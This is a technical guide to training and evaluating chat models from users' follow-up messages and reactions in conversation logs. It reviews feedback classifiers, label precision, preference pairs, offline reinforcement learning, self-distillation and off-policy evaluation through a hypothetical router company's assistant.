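The next step is to classify the message, and precise categories matter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open language model, definitions of five kinds of feedback and asked it to quote the words that contained the feedback. A simple script then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages, in case Mixtral had invented it. When they replaced the categories with a general request to find and rate signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched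 the feedback they had marked by hand. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before any answer.

WildFeedback uses a longer list, with nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanking the assistant or following its advice, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. Shi and colleagues adapted the list from earlier work in which GPT-4 derived such signs from conversations with thumb ratings. The classifier may therefore reflect the habits of people who use thumb buttons, although it is meant for users who don't.

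It isn't clear whether worked examples in the instructions help. They seemed to confuse Mixtral, but Liu and colleagues used them in a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini and got 49% of labels right across six categories, compared with 22% for Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt. A team should try both prompts on its own messages. It also needs a rule for messages that contain two judgements, such as praise for an answer followed by a request to continue from step 17. These were rare, making up only 5 of the 443 messages Liu and colleagues labelled.

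Then people check a sample by hand. At least two of them should label the same messages, because the right answer is often debatable. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of messages on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table also gives precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds.

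| Check | Target | Kappa between people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Mixtral | Any feedback | 0.65 | 43% | 58% |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | Satisfaction | 0.70 | 73% | 74% |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | Dissatisfaction | 0.54 | 83% | 48% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Negative feedback | 0.74 | 30% | 58% |

Liu and colleagues calculated a single kappa for positive, negative and no feedback together. Their detector's results also depend on the classification task. When the task was only to detect whether a message contained any feedback, precision was 61% and recall 36%.

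Newer models probably do better than these, but they can't settle cases on which people disagree. In one conversation, the assistant explained how it worked, and the user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral flagged this as a request for missing detail. The annotator treated it as a new question, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues found Mixtral's reading plausible.

### Scores, pairs and written corrections

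To train on a user's reaction, developers have to turn the label on the user's message into a label on the model reply it responds to. The simplest form is a score. Hao and colleagues give −1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and up to +1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue", without an extra model call.

A score doesn't show which part of the system was at fault. If the router company's assistant correctly summarises an outdated manual, the customer will complain about the answer even though the manual is the problem. To adjust for this, Hao and colleagues guess how much the choice of stored preferences was to blame. When the user is clearly unhappy, 90% of the score counts against that choice if the system had found nothing relevant, but only 20% does if it had found something closely related. Without this adjustment, the learned picture of each user drifted badly. A language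 model simulated the users, so the experiment is better evidence about the learning method than about how real people react.

A preference pair needs a second answer to the same request. The log may already contain one if the user complained and the assistant tried again. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest pairing the two attempts when a user rephrases, which assumes the later attempt is better. Liu and colleagues gave a reward model the replies before and after negative feedback, along with the feedback itself. The later reply scored higher only 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat. If the reward model is right, about two in five of the LMSYS pairs would label the worse reply as the better one.

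Shi and colleagues generated new answers instead. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as short and direct answers. The conversation up to the disputed reply became the prompt, and that reply became the rejected answer. To write the chosen answer, GPT-4 was given the summary and told to keep the response safe, since some users want harmful things. This produced 20,281 pairs. In an on-policy version, the model being trained wrote both answers and received the summary only when writing the chosen one.

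Shi and colleagues tested 500 of the pairs by having GPT-4 compare the two answers. When GPT-4 wasn't shown the user's preferences, it often favoured the answer that was supposed to be worse. When it was given the preferences as a checklist, it agreed with the intended order for over 70% of GPT-4's pairs but only about half of those from the smaller models. They filtered the smaller models' pairs but kept all of GPT-4's, including the ones that would have failed the filter. GPT-4 is also a fallible judge. It agreed with human experts on 57% of such comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 63%.

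A written correction gives the model a better answer to imitate, but it isn't paired with a rejected answer. The correction can be the user's own edit or a rewrite by a stronger model given the user's complaint. Methods that learn from a follow-up message without a classifier skip these conversions.

### What training on these signals achieved

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from 334,319 LMSYS conversations, with about 15 negative for every positive. They fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the tuned models to the originals 69% to 81.5% of the time.

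However, the originals were pretrained models that had never learned to chat, so almost any chat data would have helped them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned the largest, Mistral 7B, on random LMSYS answers, GPT-4 rated it above the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. The gap was four and six points with two reward models as judges. Adding complaints gained another one to four points, using KTO, a training method that takes single answers marked good or bad. So the feedback probably helped a little, but most of the improvement probably came from training on chat data.

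In WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues took models that could already chat, trained them to imitate the chosen answers, and then applied DPO to the pairs. With GPT-4's pairs, Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, corrected for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, it rose from 15.4% to 32.4%.

For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, with GPT-4 writing new answers and choosing between them. Without any user feedback, Phi 3 still reached 32.5% and 30.5%, achieving more than three quarters of each gain. Shi and colleagues write that models trained on WildFeedback consistently did better than those trained on UltraFeedback, but with GPT-4's answers, Qwen 2 did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench after training on UltraFeedback. Most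 of the improvement seems to come from GPT-4's answers, and the rest could come from users' feedback or just from more realistic prompts.

Liu and colleagues separated these explanations. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to random prompts from a log, to prompts that had drawn complaints, and to those same complaint prompts again with the complaint in view. They fine-tuned Vicuna, which could already chat, and Mistral 7B on 20,000 examples of each kind. The WildChat results were:

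| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaint prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaint prompts, complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, using the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores and by far the worst WildBench scores. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below its starting point. With LMSYS data, using the complaint also lowered both WildBench scores, and it improved only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

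MT-Bench questions average 92 tokens, while WildBench questions average 499. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. This seems plausible. In the case of the customer who meant the March invoice, the rewritten answer gives that invoice, but the prompt in the training example still doesn't mention a month. A model can't learn to predict "March" from that prompt, so it learns to fill gaps with guesses. Some complaints do generalise, though. If many users ask for labels on their charts, it makes sense for the model to label charts from the start.

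This may also explain part of the difference from WildFeedback. Summarising a complaint as a preference could remove one-off details and keep the general lesson. WildFeedback's detector also had much higher precision on complaints, though on a different sample. But the biggest difference is probably in the baselines. WildFeedback did not include a model trained on random WildChat prompts with new GPT-4 answers, the baseline that outperformed user feedback on WildBench.

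The starting model also affects how much this training helps. Liu and colleagues also trained on the original answers with KTO, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues had. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 with LMSYS data and to 5.08 with WildChat data. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench. A company that already has a working assistant is starting with a model more like Vicuna, so it should expect smaller gains than the headline results from pretrained models.

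### When a third of the labels are wrong

Suppose that 10% of the router company's 400,000 follow-up messages are real complaints, and that a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. It returns 32,000 real complaints and 18,000 false ones, so 36% of the messages it flags are not complaints. If the team turns the flagged messages into preference pairs, 18,000 replies that drew no complaint will be labeled as rejected answers.

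The false flags pile up because there are nine times as many ordinary messages as complaints. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are complaints, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of ordinary messages flagged by mistake, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same classifier's complaint labels are less reliable for requests that rarely lead to complaints. If only 2% of follow-ups about forgotten passwords are complaints, 75% of the complaint labels it assigns there will be wrong. If 30% of follow-ups about billing are complaints, only 13% of those labels will be wrong.

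A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more real complaints. A second check on the 50,000 flagged messages can do better, but only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. For the table, we assume that the stricter threshold finds 60% of complaints and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. We also assume that the second check keeps 90% of the real complaints and removes 80% of the false ones, or 30% if it makes many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

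| Method | Real complaints kept | False ones kept | Labels wrong | Real complaints lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 32,000 | 18,000 | 36% | 8,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 24,000 | 3,600 | 13% | 16,000 |
| Second check, different mistakes | 28,800 | 3,600 | 11% | 11,200 |
| Second check, similar mistakes | 28,800 | 12,600 | 30% | 11,200 |

Asking the same model again with slightly different wording would probably give results similar to the last row. People would catch more, but reading all 50,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours.

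A confidence threshold only works if the scores separate doubtful cases from clear ones. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 to over 96% of the feedback it found. A strict threshold also tends to keep complaints like "this is wrong!!" and drop ones like "sorry, I may have misunderstood, but the light is still red", so the training set overrepresents blunt customers.

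Missing some complaints may matter less than mislabelling good replies, since the company has more complaints than it needs for a first model. Accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer cases makes sense when a later step can discard the mistakes. Hao and colleagues use an extractor that finds 97.5% of stated preferences at a precision of only 37.7%, and rely on a ranking step to ignore the irrelevant ones.

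Published precision figures also depend on the base rate. Shi and colleagues report 83% precision for GPT-4's dissatisfaction labels on 50 conversations. Their reported precision, recall and accuracy together imply that experts saw dissatisfaction in about 30% of the messages and that GPT-4 flagged about 17%. In the whole dataset, GPT-4 flagged 4.4% of utterances, or 8.8% of user messages if half the utterances were the chatbot's. The sample apparently had a much higher share of complaints than the dataset, so precision across the whole dataset is probably below 83%.

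### The minimum check before training

At least two people who know the product should label a sample independently, without seeing the classifier's answers. They should read both the reply and the reaction, then judge whether the customer is unhappy with the reply and whether the reply was bad. A customer who is furious about the refund policy may have received a good explanation of it. If the labelers often find that the customer is unhappy with a reply that wasn't bad, the classifier can detect complaints perfectly and still produce bad training labels.

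The team should report precision and recall separately, because overall agreement can be high even when many complaint labels are wrong. The router company's classifier labels 93.5% of messages correctly, but 36% of its complaint labels are wrong. Its kappa is still 0.675, slightly above the 0.65 between Don-Yehiya and colleagues' two annotators.

This takes two samples. A sample of 400 flagged messages is enough to estimate a precision of 64% to within about five points. Recall requires a sample of unflagged messages, where missed complaints are rare. In the example, the classifier missed 8,000 complaints among 350,000 unflagged messages, so a sample of 400 would contain about nine. Recall could then lie between about 71% and 92%, which is precise enough to identify a very poor classifier but not to choose between two decent ones.

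The team should break down precision and recall by task and by user group, at least by language and by new and long-standing customers. Suppose the classifier's flags are right 70% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Spanish. If 85% of the flags are on English messages, the overall precision is 64%, which doesn't show that the flags are much less accurate in Spanish. Training would then treat many good Spanish answers as bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked only English conversations, so their precision and recall can't rule out this problem.

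A hundred flagged messages per group give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap that large. If a group fails, the company can leave out that group's reactions but keep its prompts, then pay people to judge new answers to them.

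## Training a first model from the log

The router company has cleaned its log, labelled the reactions and checked the labels. It can now train a first model in several ways, which differ in how much they assume about the log. Imitating liked replies assumes that those replies were good. Using reactions as scores assumes only that better replies get better reactions on average. Newer methods use the model being trained to estimate what the reply should have been, rather than accepting the old reply or the reaction as it stands.

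### Imitating the replies that people liked

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on the replies that received praise or a thumbs-up. It doesn't require preference pairs, a reward model, or known propensities.

The old model sets the ceiling. If it gave reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\log}(y \mid x)$, a perfect imitator of the liked replies gives it with probability

$$\pi_{\text{liked}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\log}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{liked} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{liked} \mid x)}$$

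Suppose the old assistant gets 60% of billing questions right, and customers give a thumbs-up to 4% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. About 86% of the liked answers are then right, so a model trained to imitate them can be right more often than the old assistant. If the assistant gets only 10% of questions about a new router right, 31% of the liked answers are right. If it gets none of them right, every liked answer is wrong, and training on those answers makes the mistakes more likely. A real model can do slightly better than the liked answers it imitates, because it has knowledge from outside the log and generalises from one kind of request to another.

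Training only on liked replies also leaves few examples. If 400 of the company's 1,000 ratings on router problems other than forgotten passwords are thumbs-ups, those 400 replies are the whole training set for all of those problems.

Imitating logged replies can make the new model worse if it is already better than the old one. As a check on its own method, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model that could already chat, on the logged replies in WildFeedback. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2, from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Because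 the experiment used all the replies, imitating only the ones users liked would probably do less harm. But filtering can only select from what the old model wrote, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues gained just a few points by choosing praised replies over random ones.

Imitating the log is mainly useful when the new model can't yet hold a conversation, or when the log contains replies from someone better than the model. If the company's staff took over the difficult chats, their replies are probably the best ones to imitate.

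### Treating reactions as scores

Imitation treats every reply it keeps as equally good and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning can use scores of any size, including negative ones, and can credit a reply for what happens several messages later. Offline reinforcement learning does this from a fixed log, without trying any new outputs, so the team can test the model before any customer uses it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, justifies the offline approach for dialogue on the grounds that a model learning live would begin by talking mostly nonsense to people. That reason is weaker now because today's models start out fluent.

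Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the idea to small chatbots. They treated each word as a separate output and estimated its value, meaning the total reward to expect from the rest of the conversation after choosing it. The usual method, Q-learning, repeatedly moves each estimate towards

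$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next word, $r$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the text that follows. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

The maximum causes trouble because it selects overestimated words as readily as good ones. The chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. If all of them were equally good and each estimate had an independent random error of typically one point, the highest estimate would be about four points too high. Words that are common in the log have smaller errors because there is more data on what follows them. The highest estimates therefore tend to belong to words that rarely appear in the log, and the update passes the inflated value back to the word before. A live learner would use the overrated word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate, but a learner with only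 a log can't make this correction.

The same thing can happen with whole replies. If customers liked one reply in 400 of 500 cases and another in both cases where it appeared, a naive learner ranks the second higher.

To restrain the learner, Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps it close to a pretrained dialogue model. This is the RLHF objective again. At the level of single words, it replaces each reward with

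$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $p$ is the pretrained model, $\pi$ is the policy and $c$ does the job of β. If the policy becomes nearly certain to use a word to which the pretrained model gives a one-in-a-million chance, it pays about 13.8 points, which can cancel a badly inflated estimate. The last term also discourages the policy from repeating a few stock phrases.

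For data, they put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's response. They defined the rewards afterwards, counting positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed and even the number of "ha"s in the user's message. Similarity between the user's words and the chatbot's also counted, as did asking questions. Then 90 paid workers talked to the trained chatbots and rated them on scales of one to seven:

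| Training method | Quality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with no restraint | 1.87 | 2.36 |
| Q-learning with the lowest of several value estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 |
| Highest-valued word among samples from the pretrained model | 1.64 | 1.87 |
| KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 |
| KL penalty, with a softened maximum | 2.33 | 3.73 |
| KL penalty, softened maximum and an average of several pretrained models | 2.60 | 3.47 |

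The unrestrained chatbot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Limiting its choice to words sampled from the pretrained model didn't help, apparently because the value estimates for ordinary language had become unrealistic. With the KL penalty, the chatbots stayed intelligible and became more cheerful and polite.

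The penalty clearly helped compared with the other offline methods, but those were weak baselines. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues say that their chatbots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model but no better ratings for quality. Training therefore raised the reward without making the conversations better in the workers' judgement.

The comparison of rewards also gives only weak support for training on users' reactions. When each reward was used alone, the five ratings summed to 15.40 for sentiment and 13.00 for upvotes and downvotes, which users rarely gave even though the instructions asked for them. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals scale better than votes. But a reward for asking questions, which doesn't depend on anything the user did, scored 14.71, higher than every user reaction except sentiment. The margins of error on all three scores overlap.

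*Human-Centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) again reports better results from implicit signals than from manual ratings. Eighty users rated the model, which significantly outperformed earlier offline methods.

These chatbots were tiny by today's standards, and few teams would now estimate a value for every word. Overestimation is still a problem, though, because a reward model fitted to the company's log can overrate kinds of reply that rarely appear there, and a KL penalty can't correct those scores.

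### Rewriting answers to fit the follow-up

A complaint often says what the answer should have been, and that information is lost when the complaint is turned into a score. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which learns from users' follow-up messages instead. The paper used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% were new attempts at a request with some feedback, while 1.25% were praise. By this count, a method that learns from follow-ups has about 20 times as much material as one that imitates praised replies. However, the paper defines feedback loosely, and its examples include a user who asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how that world's different social classes saw the practice.

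In the version called user-guided rewrites, the model receives its earlier reply and the user's follow-up, and revises the reply. The instructions tell it not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless asked, and to stay safe whatever the user wants. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair, and the earlier reply the rejected one. A reward model then scores both, and the researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower. They also discard pairs if the rejected reply was short or very poor, or if the two scores were far apart, since such pairs often come from unclear prompts. They then train the model with DPO, adding a summary of the user's preferences to the prompt. A language model writes this summary from the user's past messages, listing up to five points about how they like to receive answers.

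The other version, user-based rewards, covers requests that drew no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them, with the summary of the user's tastes as an additional input. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. Training uses online DPO, which generates new answers as the model changes. This version uses almost nothing from the log except prompts and the users' histories.

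The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B and kept conversations from 1,268 WildChat users who each had 3 to 100 conversations. They replaced every logged ChatGPT reply with one from Llama to avoid training on GPT outputs. The replacement suits DPO because both answers in a pair now come from the reference model, but users' follow-ups no longer match the replies before them. For example, a user who wrote "make it shorter" was responding to ChatGPT's reply, and Llama's might already be short. The reward model probably catches some of these cases.

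To see what the follow-ups contributed, the researchers trained a comparison model on new answers that Llama wrote without seeing its earlier reply or the feedback. For another comparison, they used a reward model without the users' histories. The table's first three results columns give the percentage of cases in which o3, an OpenAI model, preferred the tested model's answer over ChatGPT's original on held-out WildChat conversations.

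| Training | Fits the user's tastes | Follows instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, follow-up hidden | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without user history | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with user history | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

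Rewriting raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points with the user's follow-up and by 13.8 points without it. On the two public benchmarks, the follow-up added about one point or less. Users' reactions seem to help most when the test resembles the users' own conversations, which is what a company with a log should care about. The reward model without user history is far ahead of the rewrites on AlpacaEval 2 but behind them on the WildChat test, so a team that chose its method from a public leaderboard could easily choose the wrong one.

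Much of the gain from rewriting also depended on the reward model. The method gained 23.4 points on the WildChat test with filtering but only 2.5 without it, which suggests that raw rewrites are close to worthless as training data. A team without a trustworthy reward model for its subject shouldn't expect the results in the table.

Ten participants compared 50 responses each and preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They didn't compare these versions with the models trained without follow-ups, so their preferences don't show how much the follow-ups mattered.

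Training on data from all 1,268 users gave better results than training on a similar amount of data from only ten. In a separate experiment on mathematics, using feedback that identified the first wrong step without correcting it raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated, and their comments came from human annotations of each step, which located the error more reliably than most real users could.

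### Rescoring the old answer in hindsight

Rewriting requires generating a new response for every complaint and checking that response with a reward model. The self-distillation method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* needs neither step. A language model often does better after reading the user's correction, and the method trains the model to behave that way without the correction.

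The model reads the logged answer twice. On one pass it sees only the conversation so far, $x$. On the other it also sees the user's next message, $o$, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. Neither pass generates any text. Each just gives a probability for every token $y_i$ already in the answer, given the tokens before it, $y_{<i}$. The training signal is the log of the ratio:

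$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens that are more likely in hindsight (positive $A_i$) and lowers the probability of those that are less likely (negative $A_i$). The hindsight probabilities stay fixed as a target during each update.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% before the complaint and 5% after it. The comma's signal is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. If "YES" itself goes from 50% to 55%, its signal is only about +0.1. Training therefore barely changes the probability of the correct word and makes the model less likely to continue past it. Much of the probability taken from the comma should go to ending the answer.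 A thumbs-down on the whole reply would have lowered the probability of "YES" as well.

This also gives some protection against messages that aren't feedback. In one illustration, a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4. The arithmetic question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the signal is close to zero for every word. The evidence for this is a small set of illustrative conversations. The method does not protect against a user who sincerely demands something harmful.

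The main experiment used WildFeedback. About 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations had no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 interactions. The researchers trained four small models, two Qwen3 models and two checkpoints of Olmo 3. The table shows scores before and after training. The middle columns are the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, one of which has difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

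| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after imitation | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

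The only large gain is Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and the same model got worse on hard prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret a follow-up, so their hindsight is less reliable. Many of the other changes are small enough to be noise. For example, a gain of 0.4 points on IFEval, which has 541 prompts, is about two prompts.

When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. With WildFeedback's selection, it improved by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. It therefore makes sense to select conversations with relevant follow-ups, even though the method doesn't strictly require it. A useful control would have been to pair each reply with a follow-up from another conversation. If that gave similar gains, the users' words would not be the cause.

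The version that uses a log is also a biased approximation. The derivation assumes that the model being trained wrote the reply, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in WildChat. Qwen3 therefore learns what to change in sentences it might never have written, and isn't trained on its own mistakes. Correcting for this would require weighting the data by how likely each model was to write the text, but WildChat doesn't include those probabilities. The researchers tried to estimate them by fine-tuning a model on the logged replies, but this made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments.

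Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give a limit on the error:

$$\lVert g_{\log} - g_{\text{on}} \rVert \le 2\,G\,D_{\text{TV}}$$

The left side is the distance between the average update from logged text and the average update from the model's own text. $G$ is the largest update that any single partial reply can cause. $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how differently the two models write, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At 0.1, the two updates are close. At 1, the limit is $2G$, so the updates could point in opposite directions. Long replies from two different models rarely share the same opening for more than a few words, so $D_{\text{TV}}$ is probably near 1, where the limit is too loose to show that the updates are similar.

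The signal can be strong when the model writes its own replies. In a simulation with one user who liked short, casual, simple answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 95% of comparisons after 200 interactions. Learning from one simulated user with fixed preferences is much easier than learning from thousands of real customers.

### How far a correction should reach

Self-distillation turns everything a user asks for into default behaviour, to the extent that the model can interpret it. This is appropriate when a user corrects a factual error, but not when a customer wanted the March invoice, because the next customer may want April's. Li and colleagues propose SLIFT, a method published in August 2026 that determines how widely each correction should apply.

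A language model splits the follow-up into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a fix if every fully correct answer would have satisfied it, and an optional refinement if a correct answer could have left it out. Fixes should change the model's default behaviour, while refinements should apply only under some conditions. Points that are unclear, contradictory or unrelated provide no training signal. Suppose a customer asks how to reset an R200 router and then writes: "That's the button on the old model. Can I have numbered steps? And where's my invoice?" Correcting the button is a fix, numbering the steps is a refinement, and the invoice question is a new, unrelated request.

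In 15,000 conversations with real users, Qwen3-8B put only 19% of the points in the first category. It classified another 43% as refinements and judged that the other 38% contained nothing to learn. If that sorting is roughly right, methods that train on the whole follow-up mostly teach the model things that shouldn't become habits.

SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The first adapter learns the fixes by self-distillation, with an extra penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The second learns to either leave a finished answer alone or describe what to add, in which case the model revises the answer once. The second adapter doesn't receive the user's feedback when in use, so it has to determine from the request and the answer whether a refinement is appropriate. The instructions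 for building its training examples exclude details that only the feedback could justify, which should keep it from guessing "March".

The results for Ministral 3 14B after training on real conversations were:

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Fixes only, no revision step | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Full method | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Fixes and refinements both learned as defaults | 67.6 | 64.6 |
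| Revision step never taught to leave an answer alone | 57.6 | 64.1 |

The fall to 57.6 is the most useful result here. A model that always finds something to refine breaks instructions that the first answer had followed, and performs worse than it would with no training.

The case for separating fixes from refinements is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. Making both into defaults gave slightly higher scores on both measures than learning the fixes alone. Learning fixes raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only half a point. Most of the full method's gain came from the revision step, which needs an extra model call for every request and another when it revises the response. Corrections surely differ in scope, but this experiment doesn't show that sorting them makes a better default model.

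Gains were larger on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. The full method raised Qwen3-8B's average score there from 49.2 to 55.9. Li and colleagues judged 97% of the simulated feedback fully usable (relevant, specific and actionable), but only 50% of the real feedback, so results from simulated users are a poor guide to results from a real log. Even on this cleaner feedback, plain self-distillation from whole follow-ups raised Qwen3-8B only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral 3 from 49.8 to 48.7. A competing team ran those tests and trained adapters rather than the full model, so the scores may understate how well self-distillation works.

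### Choosing a first method

In studies that include a model trained on the same kind of prompts with new answers and no reactions, that model usually achieves most of the gain. The router company should train such a model first, because it costs little more than the compute and provides a baseline for judging methods that use reactions. The company should then compare it with a model trained on reactions, using held-out requests from its own customers. The results should be broken down by request type, because average scores can hide losses like Qwen3-4B's on hard prompts.

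The company has 400,000 follow-ups, few ratings and no pairs, so its next attempt should use the follow-ups. The choice between rewriting and rescoring depends mostly on whether it has a reward model that can tell a correct reset procedure from one that only sounds plausible. Without such a model, it is safer to rescore, using conversations where the follow-up clearly concerns the reply. If the log fits more than one row of the table, as often happens, the company can start with the kind of record it has checked most carefully.

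| What the log holds | First method | What else it needs | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | Imitate liked replies if the model can't yet chat. Otherwise use KTO on liked and disliked replies, staying close to the starting model. | Enough ratings outside the commonest requests | The new model already answers better than the old one, or users mostly reward flattery |
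| Preference pairs | DPO | A starting model similar to the one that wrote the answers, or a round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers | The better answer in most pairs is still poor |
| Follow-ups only | Rewrite and filter if there is a good reward model. Otherwise use self-distillation. | A sample that people have checked for relevance, and a model large enough to interpret corrections | Most follow-ups are new requests or details that apply to one customer |
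| Prompts only | Have the current model write several answers, choose the best and worst, and train on those pairs | A reward model, a program that can check answers, or people to judge them | Nothing available can judge the answers reliably |

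## Testing a new model on old logs

The router company now has a candidate to replace its assistant. Before any customer talks to the candidate, the company wants to know whether it would solve more problems than the old assistant. The log records how customers fared with the old assistant's replies, but the candidate would often reply differently. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new policy would do from data that another policy produced. It can work well when both policies choose among a few options and the old one tried them all. It mostly fails for long free-text answers, so the company would do better to pay people to judge new answers from the candidate.

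### Reweighting old outcomes

The quantity to estimate is the candidate's average reward. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the candidate gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, this is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The log contains replies drawn from the logging policy $\pi_{\log}$ instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_{\log}(y \mid x)$ leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over logged replies:

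$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_{\log}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\log}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\log}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Inverse propensity weighting tests a new model on old logs by giving more weight to replies that the new model would produce more often than the old assistant, and less weight to the others.

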